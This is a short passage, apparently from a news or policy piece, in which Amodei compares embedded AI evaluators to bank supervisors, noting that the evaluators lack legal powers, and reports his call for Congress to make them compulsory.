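Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, while the evaluators are there because the company invited them. They can report that a company broke a promise, but they cannot order it to stop. Amodei now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would at least prevent a company from sending them away after an unwelcome report.
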